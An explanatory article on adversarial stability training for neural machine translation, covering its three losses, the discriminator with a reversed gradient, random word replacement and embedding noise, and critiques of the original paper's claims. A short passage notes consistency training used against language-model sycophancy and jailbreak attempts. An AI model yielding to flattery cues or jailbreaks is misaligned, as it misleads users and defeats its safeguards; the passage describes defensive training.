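# Adversarial stability training against word-level and feature-level noise in translation models

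## Translation models and bounded changes to their input

Neural machine translation uses a single neural network to translate sentences from one language (the source) into another (the target). The network learns from a parallel corpus, a large collection of sentences paired with human translations. This approach became dominant around 2016 and remains so. However, a typing error, a word misrecognised by speech recognition software or even a synonym sometimes changes the translation far more than it changes the meaning of the source sentence.

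Adversarial stability training (AST) aims to make translation models less sensitive to small changes in their input. In *Towards Robust Neural Machine Translation*, Cheng, Tu and colleagues (2018) trained a model to behave the same way on a sentence and on a slightly altered copy of it. They made the copy either by replacing some of the words (word-level noise) or by adding a small random vector to the numbers that represent each word inside the model (feature-level noise). It is hard to define a slight alteration for text, and much of the later work addresses this problem.

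### From sentence to vectors and back

The standard design of the period is the encoder-decoder model. Its encoder takes in the source sentence $x = x_1, \dots, x_M$ and looks up each word's embedding, a learned vector, in a table. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) used embeddings of 620 numbers in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. Words with similar uses tend to have similar embeddings. Further layers turn the embeddings into a sequence of hidden vectors, one for each source word, which represent the words in their context.

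The AST paper used a recurrent network, whose encoder processes the sentence once in each direction and joins the two results at each position, so every hidden vector depends on every word. The decoder generates the translation one word at a time. Before each word, it takes an average of the hidden vectors, weighted by a learned attention mechanism, and combines this average with the words already generated to assign a probability to each possible next word. The transformer, a 2017 design that most later work uses, replaces the two passes with more attention but still turns words into embeddings, embeddings into hidden vectors, and hidden vectors into output.

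One altered source word can disturb the output in two ways. It shifts the hidden vectors at all positions, and if the decoder then writes a different word early on, that word affects the prediction of every later one. Cheng and colleagues liken this to the butterfly effect.

The model's probability for a whole translation $y = y_1, \dots, y_N$ is the product of the probabilities of its words:

$$P(y \mid x; \theta) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} P(y_n \mid y_{<n}, x; \theta)$$

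where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<n}$ for the words before the $n$-th. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the loss, $-\log P(y \mid x; \theta)$, as small as possible on average over the corpus. Suppose a human translation has three words, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. The product is 0.1 and the loss, in natural logarithms, is about 2.3. If a change to the source pulls the last probability down to 0.025, the loss rises to about 4.6, even though the first two words are as likely as before. During training the decoder always receives the earlier words of the human translation. When it translates for real it has only its own earlier words to go on, so its mistakes can build up.

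Most large language models have only a decoder, which reads the source as the start of its text and continues with the translation. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that most of the 36 systems entered in that year's main translation contest used large language models. Some recent models still have encoders. For Meta's 1,600-language translation project, described in *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) built both encoder-decoder and decoder-only models. The lack of a separate encoder matters for AST because, although a decoder-only model has embeddings and a loss, it has no encoder output that a training method could compare across two inputs.

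### Word pieces and BLEU

An embedding table has a limited number of entries. Around 2015 a typical model had entries for 30,000 to 50,000 words and none for the rest. Sennrich and colleagues addressed this by splitting rare words into pieces using byte pair encoding. The algorithm starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in the training text, merges that pair into a new symbol and repeats. From a toy dictionary of "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider" it learns the pieces "low" and "er", and can then write the unseen word "lower" as "low" plus "er". Its only setting is the number of merges, which the AST paper set to 30,000 or 40,000 depending on the language pair. So when researchers in this field write about replacing a "word", they often mean a vocabulary entry, which may be a whole word or a piece of one.

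The usual yardstick for the result is BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one, the reference. For each $n$ from 1 to 4, let $p_n$ be the share of $n$-word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference. Then

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \times B \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $B$ is a penalty that falls below 1 when the output is shorter than the reference. Identical texts score 100. Real systems score far lower, because a sentence has many good translations and the reference is only one of them. The best single models that Sennrich and colleagues trained for English to German reached 22.8.

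BLEU compares strings of words without considering their meaning, which Alastruey and colleagues count among the obstacles to measuring progress. How much this matters depends on the use. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) compared automatic scores with human ratings on data from the 2026 edition of the same contest. On single passages, a variant of BLEU computed on word pieces had a correlation of 0.566 with the human ratings, compared with 0.744 for the team's own judge, based on a large language model. For ranking whole systems, the two were close, at 0.885 and 0.920 on a measure of agreement. The AST experiments report BLEU over whole test sets, which is the use it suits best.

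### One synonym

The 2018 paper's opening example is a Chinese sentence about building a program to play the board game Go, *tamen bupa kunnan zuochu weiqi AI*. The model translated it as "They are not afraid of difficulties to make Go AI." When Cheng and colleagues replaced *bupa* with *buwei*, which also means "be not afraid of", the model produced "They are not afraid to make Go AI." It translated the new word correctly but dropped "difficulties", the translation of the unchanged word *kunnan*. The paper calls the second translation completely distorted, which is a strong description for the loss of two words. Still, one would expect a replacement to affect the translation of unchanged words if every hidden vector depends on every word.

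To measure how common this is, Cheng and colleagues replaced one word with a synonym in each sentence of a test set and translated both versions. The translation changed for 69.74% of the sentences. They also computed BLEU between the two sets of translations, using the translations of the original sentences as the reference, and got 79.01. This score is not comparable to the 22.8 above because it compares the model's output with its own output, so a model whose translations did not change would have scored 100.

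Suppose each translation has 28 words, roughly the average English sentence length in the paper's Chinese-English training data, and 70% of the translations change. If each changed translation differed from its old version by one substituted word somewhere in the middle, BLEU would be about 93. Lowering BLEU to 79 would take about three scattered substitutions per changed translation. So swapping one source word typically changed several words in the translation, or reordered them with the same effect on the score.

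The paper does not report how many of the changed translations contain errors, so 69.74% measures instability and is at best an upper limit on damage. A changed translation may be just as good as the original, since English also has synonyms. A good translator who saw *buwei* instead of *bupa* might reasonably have written "undaunted by".

A translation that stays the same when the input changes is not necessarily correct. *Translation Entropy* (2025) measures how often one source word can replace another without changing the output. In MarianMT, an English-to-French model, replacing "Nice" with "nice" or "lovey" fairly often left the translation unchanged. The first replacement should not affect the French. It is less clear that the second shouldn't, and a model that treats "Nice" and "lovey" as the same word loses a difference in meaning.

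### What counts as a small change

Cheng, Jiang and Macherey (2019), in *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs*, wrote down a definition that makes the problem precise. (Yong Cheng is the first author of both this paper and the 2018 one.) Given a source sentence $x$ and its reference translation $y$, the adversarial examples are the solutions of

$$\left\{ x' \;\middle|\; R(x', x) \le \epsilon,\ \underset{x'}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ J(x', y; \theta) \right\}$$

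Here $x'$ is an altered version of the sentence. The distance measure $R(x', x)$ is a number for how noticeable the alteration is, and the bound $\epsilon$ is the most that the rules allow, so $R$ and $\epsilon$ between them mark out a neighbourhood around $x$. The function $J$ measures how badly the model with parameters $\theta$ goes wrong on $x'$. The "argmax" picks out whichever $x'$ in the neighbourhood makes $J$ largest. For translation, the 2019 paper sets

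$$J(x', y; \theta) = -\log P(y \mid x'; \theta)$$

which is the ordinary training loss, computed on the altered source but with the old reference. An adversarial example in this sense is the nearby sentence that makes the original's correct translation least likely.

Such a neighbourhood is too large to search exhaustively. A sentence of 28 words and a vocabulary of 30,000 allow about 840,000 ways to replace one word and more than 300 billion ways to replace two. Cheng and colleagues call an exact solution intractable, and in 2019 they used the model's gradients to estimate which replacements would be damaging. Their method is white-box, meaning that it needs access to the model's parameters.

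The definition also assumes that $y$, which stays fixed, remains a correct translation of $x'$, and only a well-chosen $R$ can ensure this. The 2019 paper's opening example fits this assumption poorly. A transformer translated a Chinese sentence as "he is a handicapped person, my daughter is in good health". After the researchers changed the character for "he" to the one for "she", the output began "one of her handicapped people". That is a bad translation, but a model that kept "he" would also have been wrong, even though its loss against the old reference would have been low.

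With images this difficulty hardly arises. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start from the fact that digital pictures often store each pixel in 8 bits, and so discard any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range from dark to light. A classifier has no good reason to respond to a change below that precision. Hence a simple bound: take the largest change to any single pixel, known as the max norm, and require

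$$R(x', x) = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon$$

Changing each pixel by at most $\epsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest step that 8 bits can record, changed the image classifier GoogLeNet's classification of a picture that looked the same to a person. Subtracting the original picture from the altered one is enough to check the bound, and the correct label is not in dispute.

Words are discrete, so they cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. Even the closest vocabulary entry to "he" is a different word. Cheng and colleagues observe that changing even one word is perceptible, and they concede that imperceptibility is hard to define precisely. One approach is to bound changes to the embeddings, which can be arbitrarily small, though the altered vectors may not correspond to any real sentence. The other is to use only real words and measure how much a replacement matters. Researchers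 have since proposed many such measures, from counts of changed characters to scores for similarity of meaning.

### Two meanings of "adversarial"

The word "adversarial" has two histories in this subject. In the first, the adversary chooses the input. This sense, used in the definition above, comes from work on images, where usage was never quite settled. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) applies the term to the output of any procedure that aims at an approximate worst case, whether or not the model is fooled. Goodfellow, who coined the phrase "adversarial example", dropped the requirement that the change be small in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), and asks only that an attacker designed the input to cause a mistake. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that the small-change rule does not capture real security concerns, but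 allows that there are other reasons to study such inputs. AST was developed for such other reasons, since its 2018 paper is concerned with speech recognition errors, misspellings and typos rather than an attacker. The 2019 translation paper gives a worst-case formula but calls all perturbed inputs adversarial, including those that come from natural noise.

The second meaning of "adversarial" comes from generative adversarial networks, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. Here the adversaries are two networks that train against each other. In AST, these are the translation model's encoder and a discriminator. The discriminator is trained to classify the encoder's hidden vectors as coming from a clean sentence or an altered one, while the encoder is trained to make the two kinds of vectors indistinguishable. The discriminator does not affect how the sentence is altered.

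AST is adversarial in this second sense only. It draws its replacement words and small vectors at random rather than searching for the ones that would raise the loss most. Random changes can have a much smaller effect than worst-case changes of the same size. Suppose a model multiplies each of an image's 784 pixels by a weight and adds up the results, with all the weights equal in size. Moving each pixel up or down by $\epsilon$ at random typically changes the total 28 times less (the square root of 784) than moving every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the most harmful direction, because the random effects mostly cancel.

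Goodfellow and colleagues found much the same in experiments on images of handwritten digits. Their network misclassified 89.4% of the worst-case images they made for it. Training on such images reduced the error to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size hardly helped. The error was 86.2% when every pixel moved up or down by the full amount, and 90.4% when the amount also varied. These networks had no discriminator and worked on images rather than sentences, so the figures cannot be carried over to AST. But they are reason enough not to assume that a model that scores well under random noise would withstand changes chosen to hurt it.

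## How stability training works: from images in 2016 to translation in 2018

Stability training began with photographs. Compressing, resizing or cropping a picture leaves small differences that a person would not notice but that can considerably change an image network's output. *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2016) shows two neighbouring video frames that look identical, yet a leading classifier gave one a 27% probability of showing a fox and the other 63%. The difference between the frames was accidental rather than designed to fool the network, and AST later dealt with the same kind of failure in translation.

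### A second term in the loss

Zheng and colleagues keep the original training loss and add a penalty for instability. Let $L_0(x;\theta)$ be the loss on the original task, $f(x)$ the network's output for image $x$, and $x'$ a noisy copy of $x$. The new loss is

$$L(x, x'; \theta) = L_0(x; \theta) + \alpha\, D(f(x), f(x'))$$

where $D$ measures how far apart the two outputs are, and the weight $\alpha$ sets how much that counts. ($D$ compares outputs, whereas the distance measure $R$ compares inputs.) The penalty would be useless on its own, because a network that gave every image the same output would bring it down to zero. The first term rules that out.

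The choice of $D$ depends on the task. For ranking images by similarity, the network turns each image into a list of 64 numbers, and $D$ is the straight-line distance between two such lists. For classification, Zheng and colleagues use the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another:

$$D = \sum_j P(y_j \mid x)\, \log \frac{P(y_j \mid x)}{P(y_j \mid x')}$$

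Here $j$ runs over the classes. $D$ is zero if the two sets of probabilities agree. If the 63% frame were the clean image and the 27% frame were its copy, with "fox" and "not fox" as the only classes, $D$ would be about 0.28. The 2016 paper instead gives the cross-entropy, $-\sum_j P(y_j \mid x) \log P(y_j \mid x')$, which also falls when the prediction for the clean image becomes more confident.

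To make the noisy copy, they added independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$ to each pixel. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and they tried values of $\sigma$ from 0.01 to 0.4. They chose generic noise because real distortions come in too many kinds to list, and training against one kind does not protect against the others. Their formal definition of the method only allows copies within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so in practice the copies stay within that distance with high probability, but not always.

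Training with generic noise also improved accuracy under a real distortion, heavy image compression. On compressed copies of the ImageNet classification test images, the stability-trained network's top prediction was correct for 67.9%, compared with 61.1% for the ordinary network. On the clean images, the figures were 77.9% and 77.8%.

### Keeping the task loss off the noisy copies

Data augmentation is a simpler way to use noisy copies. It adds them to the training set with their original labels, so the loss contains $L_0(x')$ and needs no $D$. Zheng and colleagues tried this on the ranking task. Each test item had a query image, a similar image and a less similar one. The score was the number of items ranked correctly minus the number ranked incorrectly, counting only items where one of the two candidates was among the 30 results closest to the query. The network scored 7,312 without noise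 augmentation, 6,300 with noise of $\sigma = 0.1$ and 5,065 with $\sigma = 0.2$.

These are losses of 14% and then 31%. Zheng and colleagues call this underfitting, meaning that the network no longer learned the original task properly. So they computed $L_0$ on clean images only and used the noisy copies only in $D$. With stability training, the score on clean images was 7,368, slightly above the ordinary network's. One of their stabilised networks for detecting near-duplicate images used $\sigma = 0.2$, the same noise strength that had lowered the score so much when used for augmentation.

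Later work on images suggests that the damage came largely from how they mixed in the noise. Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019), in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, compared augmentation with stability training on 200 ImageNet classes. Augmentation with badly chosen settings could ruin accuracy on clean images. Leaving about half of the training images clean recovered some of that accuracy, but somewhat lowered accuracy at the noise level they considered realistic. The results of stability training depended much less on the settings.

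In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020), Rusak, Schott and colleagues got better results from augmentation by tuning $\sigma$, starting from a trained network and keeping half of every batch clean. Their network beat almost all earlier defences on a benchmark of corrupted ImageNet pictures. In an earlier study that found only small gains, the network was trained from scratch with noise on every image. The 2016 warning therefore holds for strong noise applied carelessly, but is weaker evidence against augmentation in general.

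### The three losses of AST

AST takes the idea of a clean sentence and an altered copy from this line of work, but it does compute the task loss on the altered copies. For a source sentence $x$, its reference translation $y$ and an altered source $x'$, Cheng and colleagues minimise a sum of three losses over the training corpus:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)} \Big( \mathcal{L}_{\text{true}}(x, y) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}(x, x') + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{noisy}}(x', y) \Big)$$

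The first, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{true}}$, is the ordinary translation loss $-\log P(y \mid x)$. The invariance loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}$, applies to the encoder and comes from the discriminator. The noisy loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{noisy}} = -\log P(y \mid x')$, is the translation loss computed on the altered source with the same reference. In the earlier three-word example, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{true}}$ would be 2.3 and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{noisy}}$ would be 4.6. Training on both raises the reference's probability for the altered sentence while maintaining it for the original.

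The general objective sums the last two losses over a set of altered copies of each sentence. To save time, Cheng and colleagues made only one copy per sentence at each training step. They chose $\alpha = \beta = 1$ after a search on the validation data, so clean and altered sentences count equally in the translation loss. They also started from a model already trained in the ordinary way. Rusak and colleagues later found that augmentation works well on images under the same two conditions, an even mix and a trained starting point. This may be why the underfitting of 2016 did not reappear. In AST's ablation, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{noisy}}$ contributed more than $\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}$.

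The 2018 paper mentions the KL divergence between $P(y \mid x)$ and $P(y \mid x')$ as an alternative for $\mathcal{L}_{\text{noisy}}$ that is closer to the image method. This version uses the model's predictions for the clean sentence as the target for the altered one. If the model mistranslates the clean sentence, it is trained to repeat the mistake on the altered one, whereas a human reference would usually still be right. But the KL version needs no reference, so it can use sentences that nobody has translated.

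Cheng, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Breaking the Data Barrier*, used this second advantage when they applied AST to speech translation, where software first transcribes the speech and a translation model then translates the transcript. (Qiao Cheng, the first author, is not the Yong Cheng of the 2018 paper.) They had recordings with both human and automatic transcripts. To avoid depending on existing translations of them, they had the model translate each human transcript and used its output as the reference translation for the automatic one.

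Developers of large language models have arrived at much the same procedure. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes Bias-Augmented Consistency Training, which takes the model's answer to a plain prompt and trains the model to give that answer when the prompt also contains a flattery cue or an attempt to get around its safety rules. These additions can be long, so the change to the input is not necessarily small. The trainer decides which part of the input should not affect the answer.

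### The discriminator and the reversed gradient

The invariance loss takes the place of $D$ in the image method, but it acts on the encoder's hidden vectors instead of the final output. Write $G(x)$ for the sequence of hidden vectors that the encoder produces from $x$. The discriminator, also written $D$ in the literature and here $D_{\text{dis}}$ to keep it apart from the distance, takes such a sequence and outputs a probability that it came from a clean sentence. For one sentence and its copy,

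$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}(x, x') = -\log D_{\text{dis}}(G(x)) - \log\big(1 - D_{\text{dis}}(G(x'))\big)$$

This is the discriminator's classification error. If the discriminator assigns the clean encoding a 0.9 probability of being clean and the altered one 0.2, the loss is 0.11 + 0.22, or about 0.33. If it cannot distinguish the two and assigns 0.5 to both, the loss is 0.69 + 0.69, or about 1.39.

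Sentences differ in length, but a classifier needs an input of fixed size, so AST's discriminator uses the design from *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (2014). A filter, a small set of learned weights, slides along the sequence and computes one number for each window of neighbouring vectors. The network keeps only each filter's largest number, so every filter contributes one value regardless of sentence length. The discriminator has filters for windows of three, four and five vectors, and a final layer turns their values into a probability.

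Training should lower $\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}$ for the discriminator and raise it for the encoder. The usual practice with generative adversarial networks is to update the two in turn. AST updates them together by means of a device from Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. Their gradient reversal layer sits between the encoder and the discriminator. It leaves the vectors unchanged on the way forward, and on the way back it multiplies the gradient by a negative number, which in AST is −1. A step of AST then runs like this:

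1. Take a batch of sentence pairs and make one altered copy of each source sentence.
2. Run the originals and the copies through the same encoder.
3. Run the decoder on both sets of hidden vectors, with the same reference translations, to get $\mathcal{L}_{\text{true}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{noisy}}$. Run the discriminator on both sets to get $\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}$.
4. Compute the gradients, flip the sign of the one that passes from $\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}$ into the encoder, and update all the parameters at once.

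With plain gradient descent and a step size $\eta$, the changes to the parameters of the encoder, decoder and discriminator would be

$$\Delta\theta_{\text{enc}} = -\eta\, \nabla_{\theta_{\text{enc}}} \big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{true}} + \beta \mathcal{L}_{\text{noisy}} - \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}\big)$$

$$\Delta\theta_{\text{dec}} = -\eta\, \nabla_{\theta_{\text{dec}}} \big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{true}} + \beta \mathcal{L}_{\text{noisy}}\big), \qquad \Delta\theta_{\text{dis}} = -\eta\, \nabla_{\theta_{\text{dis}}}\, \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}$$

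(Cheng and colleagues used Adam, a common refinement of gradient descent.) The minus sign before $\alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}$ in the first line is easy to miss, because the printed objective has a plus sign there and Cheng and colleagues write in one passage of the 2018 paper that the encoder's parameters minimise $\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}$. In the section on the discriminator, they write that the parameters maximise it, which matches the reversed gradient. An encoder that minimised the loss would make altered sentences easier for the discriminator to detect.

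The discriminator is used only during training, so the translation model keeps its original architecture and speed. Training takes more computation because every step processes twice as many sentences.

### Matching sets of encodings, not pairs

A discriminator makes two encodings alike indirectly. Penalising the distance between them, as Zheng and colleagues did with outputs, would be more direct, but it is a different objective. A distance penalty compares each sentence with its own noisy copy, whereas the discriminator receives one encoding at a time and predicts whether it came from an original sentence or a noisy copy.

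*A Mathematical Introduction to Generative Adversarial Nets (GAN)* (2020) explains that in the ideal solution to such a contest, the two distributions are equal and the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere. For AST, this would mean that altered sentences, taken together, produce the same distribution of encodings as clean ones, but it would not determine which encoding each altered sentence produces.

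An adversarial loss can make the encodings of clean and altered sentences match as groups without matching each sentence to its own altered copy. Suppose two clean sentences have the single-number encodings 1 and 3, and their altered copies have the encodings 3 and 1, respectively. Both groups contain a 1 and a 3, so no discriminator can do better than chance, yet the average squared distance within a pair is 4. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2017) describes the same problem in a method that turns pictures of horses into pictures of zebras. An adversarial loss could ensure that the results looked like zebras as a group, but it could not tie each result to its own original, so the method needed another loss to do that.

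In AST, the noisy loss helps match the encoding of each altered sentence to that of its original. If an altered sentence had the encoding of an unrelated sentence, the decoder would write the wrong translation and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{noisy}}$ would be high. Such a swap is also unlikely because the same encoder processes both versions and most of the words are identical. But the encodings in a pair can still differ in ways that do not show up in the group as a whole, and neither loss directly penalises those differences.

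Recent methods for language models do penalise it. Activation Consistency Training, which *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives in full, runs a model on a clean prompt and on the same prompt with added text, and compares the internal vectors at each of the model's $L$ layers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \frac{\alpha}{L} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \text{MSE}\big(h_\ell^{\text{clean}},\, h_\ell^{\text{altered}}\big)$$

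MSE is the mean squared error, which would be 4 in the toy case. The method needs no separate encoder, so it also suits decoder-only models. It treats the clean vectors as fixed, so each step pulls the altered encoding towards the clean one and never the reverse. AST does not fix the clean vectors. Its reversed gradient reaches the encoder through both terms of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}$, so the encoder can also make clean and altered sentences harder to tell apart by changing how it encodes the clean ones, as long as $\mathcal{L}_{\text{true}}$ stays low. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) adds two more quantities that training could hold steady: the hidden states inside a model's feed-forward layers and its attention weights.

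The discriminator made sense in its original setting, where Ganin and colleagues had labelled examples of one kind, such as book reviews, and only unlabelled examples of another, such as film reviews. With no pairs to compare, they could only match groups. They relied on a theorem that limits the error on the second kind. Leaving aside terms that depend on the amount of data, this error is at most the sum of three things: the error on the first kind, a measure of how well a classifier can tell the two kinds apart, and the error of the best single classifier for both. The usual estimate of the second term is $2(1 - 2e)$, where $e$ is the error rate of the best classifier at telling the kinds apart. It ranges from 0 for pure guessing to 2 for perfect separation.

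Speech translation is closer to that setting than AST is, since the automatic transcripts come without translations and often differ in length from the human ones. AST has the pairs and a reference for each altered sentence, and its word replacements and embedding noise leave the number of words unchanged. Cheng and colleagues could therefore have compared hidden vectors directly, position by position. They do not report trying this, so we cannot tell from their results whether the discriminator was the better choice.

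### What a fooled discriminator proves

During AST training, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}$ settled at around 0.68 after about 100,000 iterations. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the discriminator was outputting 0.5 for both clean and altered sentences, and that the encoder therefore behaved almost identically on the two.

The first half of this depends on whether the reported 0.68 is the sum or the average of the formula's two terms. At pure guessing, the sum would be 1.39 and the average 0.69, so 0.68 fits pure guessing well if it is the average. If it is the sum, the discriminator was still giving the right answer a typical probability of about 0.71. The average is more likely, since training software commonly averages such losses over all examples.

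An encoding can still contain information that the discriminator fails to detect. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) used the same reversed gradient to try to remove information from the encodings of tweets. Their encoder served a classifier of positive and negative sentiment, while a discriminator tried to detect whether each tweet was in African-American English, which they used as a stand-in for the writer's race. By the end of training, the discriminator was right 49.0% of the time, no better than chance. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier of the same design as the discriminator on its output. The new classifier was right 56.0% of the time on the same data and 59.7% of the time on tweets not used in the adversarial training.

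Without the adversarial training, a classifier had reached 64.5%, so the method had removed part of the information. Larger discriminators, heavier weights and multiple discriminators helped to some extent, but none removed everything. A discriminator trained alongside an encoder has to keep adjusting as the encoder changes, so its failure shows only that this discriminator failed at that point in training. The discriminator in AST also keeps only the largest response of each filter. The 2018 AST paper reports no test with a freshly trained classifier, so its 0.68 is good evidence that the encodings became harder to tell apart, but not that they became the same.

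Adversarial learning also makes training less steady. AST starts from a trained translation model, and the new losses made it worse at first, so stopping a run early could make the method look ineffective. BLEU on the validation set fell by as much as 7 points before recovering and passing its starting value, and it kept oscillating after that. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the combination of random alterations and adversarial learning. In the speech translation experiments, the discriminator's loss also harmed the translation of clean text at first. The harm faded as training went on, but a larger $\alpha$ made the curves more unstable.

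### Word-level noise

The method so far works with any way of altering a sentence. Cheng and colleagues tried two. In the first, which they call lexical, they choose positions in the sentence at random and replace the words there. The number of words replaced is

$$\max(0.2\,|x|,\ 1)$$

where $|x|$ is the length of the sentence. That is a fifth of the words, and at least one. The Chinese side of their training data averages about 22 words per sentence, so a typical sentence has four or so replacements. This is a good deal rougher than the single synonym in the paper's opening example.

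The replacement for a word $x_i$ comes from the whole source vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$, apart from $x_i$ itself, with probability

$$P(x \mid x_i) = \frac{\exp\{\cos(\mathbf{E}[x_i], \mathbf{E}[x])\}}{\sum_{v \in \mathcal{V} \setminus x_i} \exp\{\cos(\mathbf{E}[x_i], \mathbf{E}[v])\}}$$

$\mathbf{E}[x]$ is the embedding of $x$. The cosine of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Words with similar embeddings are more likely to replace each other, so, according to the paper, a word can be replaced by one with a similar meaning.

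The formula as printed hardly does this. The following is a calculation from the formula, not a result from the paper. A cosine is never above 1 or below −1, so $\exp\{\cos\}$ always lies between $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ and $e \approx 2.72$. No word can be more than $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as any other, and in a vocabulary of 30,000 that advantage drowns in numbers. Take the most favourable case imaginable, where the 50 nearest words point in exactly the same direction as $x_i$ and all the others in exactly the opposite direction. The 50 nearest then share a probability of

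$$\frac{50\,e}{50\,e + 29{,}949\,e^{-1}} \approx 1.2\%$$

Real embeddings are not arranged like that. If the 50 nearest words have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to $x_i$ and the rest are orthogonal to it, the probability of drawing one of the 50 is 0.3%, compared with 0.17% if words were drawn uniformly at random. Even in the extreme case, about 95 out of 100 sentences with four replacements would have no replacement from the 50 words nearest to the original.

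Two small changes to the code would alter this completely, and the paper mentions neither. One is to shorten the list of candidates, as Cheng and colleagues did in 2019, when they allowed only the ten words that a language model rated most likely at that position. The other is to sharpen the distribution by dividing the cosine by a small number $\tau$, known as a temperature, before taking the exponential. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2018), in *SwitchOut*, derive a general formula for altering training sentences that includes such a temperature. In that form, AST's printed formula has $\tau = 1$. The effect of other values, with the same assumed cosines of 0.6 and 0, would be:

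| How the replacement is drawn | Share going to the 50 nearest words |
|---|---|
| Uniformly from the vocabulary | 0.17% |
| Printed formula ($\tau = 1$) | 0.3% |
| $\tau = 0.1$ | 40% |
| $\tau = 0.05$ | 99.6% |

Unless the code did something of the kind, most replacements in AST were unrelated words. In that case, the noise was limited by the number of words changed and hardly at all by similarity of meaning. In the earlier definition, $R(x', x)$ is then the number of positions at which the two sentences differ (the Hamming distance), and $\epsilon$ is a fifth of the sentence length.

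SwitchOut makes the same choice explicitly. Wang and colleagues use Hamming distance as their measure. For both the source and target sentences, they draw the number of words to change, with small numbers more likely, and then pick the new words uniformly from the vocabulary. This raised English-to-German BLEU from 21.73 to 22.78. In a 2019 paper, Cheng and colleagues ran SwitchOut and word-level AST on the same transformer, and the two averaged 43.9 and 44.0 BLEU over five Chinese-English test sets. The similar scores are consistent with similar noise but don't prove it, because the methods differ in other ways, notably in AST's discriminator.

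This changes what the model learns from the noisy loss. In the sentence about the Go program, suppose the random word "Tuesday" replaces *kunnan*, "difficulties". The reference still contains "difficulties", and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{noisy}}$ penalises the model for not writing it. Since the word is no longer in the source, the model can only guess it from the rest of the sentence, from what people are typically not afraid of. This training resembles filling in blanks, and a related method, word dropout, creates actual blanks by setting the embeddings of random words to zero. Training with random replacements should help with garbled words, but it is less clear that it teaches the model to treat synonyms alike. It also rewards the model for overriding a word that is actually in the source.

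### Feature-level noise

The second method leaves the words alone and shifts their embeddings. For every word in the sentence,

$$\mathbf{E}[x'_i] = \mathbf{E}[x_i] + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}, \qquad \boldsymbol{\epsilon} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 \mathbf{I})$$

which means that each number in the embedding receives its own small Gaussian shift with standard deviation $\sigma$. (This bold $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is a random vector and has nothing to do with the bound $\epsilon$.) Cheng and colleagues give much the same reason as Zheng and colleagues did for pixels: nobody can list all the positions and kinds of error in advance, so they wanted noise that stood for errors in general. They set $\sigma$ to 0.01.

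The whole vector shifts by a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, because the squares of its $d$ independent shifts add up to about $d\sigma^2$. The paper does not give the size of its embeddings, but for an assumed 512 numbers the length is $0.01 \times \sqrt{512} \approx 0.23$. A Gaussian has no strict upper limit, but in so many dimensions the large and small shifts average out, so the length hardly varies. Its standard deviation is about 0.007, and the probability of a length above 0.3 is less than one in a billion billion. In practice, the noise is therefore bounded and moves every word by about the same distance in a random direction.

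As with the random pixel changes described earlier, little of this shift points in the most harmful direction. The part that does is typically only $\sigma$, about a twenty-third of the total. Researchers had already begun to aim embedding noise in that direction in 2017.

Whether a shift of 0.23 is large depends on the length of the embeddings, which the paper does not give either. The formula also doesn't stop the model from learning longer embeddings during training, which would make the same noise relatively smaller. The paper calls 0.01 the "standard variance", and if that means the variance $\sigma^2$, the standard deviation is 0.1 and the shift is ten times as long, about 2.3.

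The ordinary model that AST started from had also been trained with disturbed embeddings, through dropout, a routine technique that sets randomly chosen numbers to zero at each step. At a dropout rate of 10% (the paper gives no rate), and with the usual rescaling of the remaining numbers, this shifts an embedding by about a third of its own length. For any embedding longer than about 0.7, that shift is larger than the 0.23 that AST adds. So any benefit from feature-level noise cannot simply come from exposing the model to imprecise embeddings for the first time. AST also adds a second pass over every sentence, a discriminator and a further period of training.

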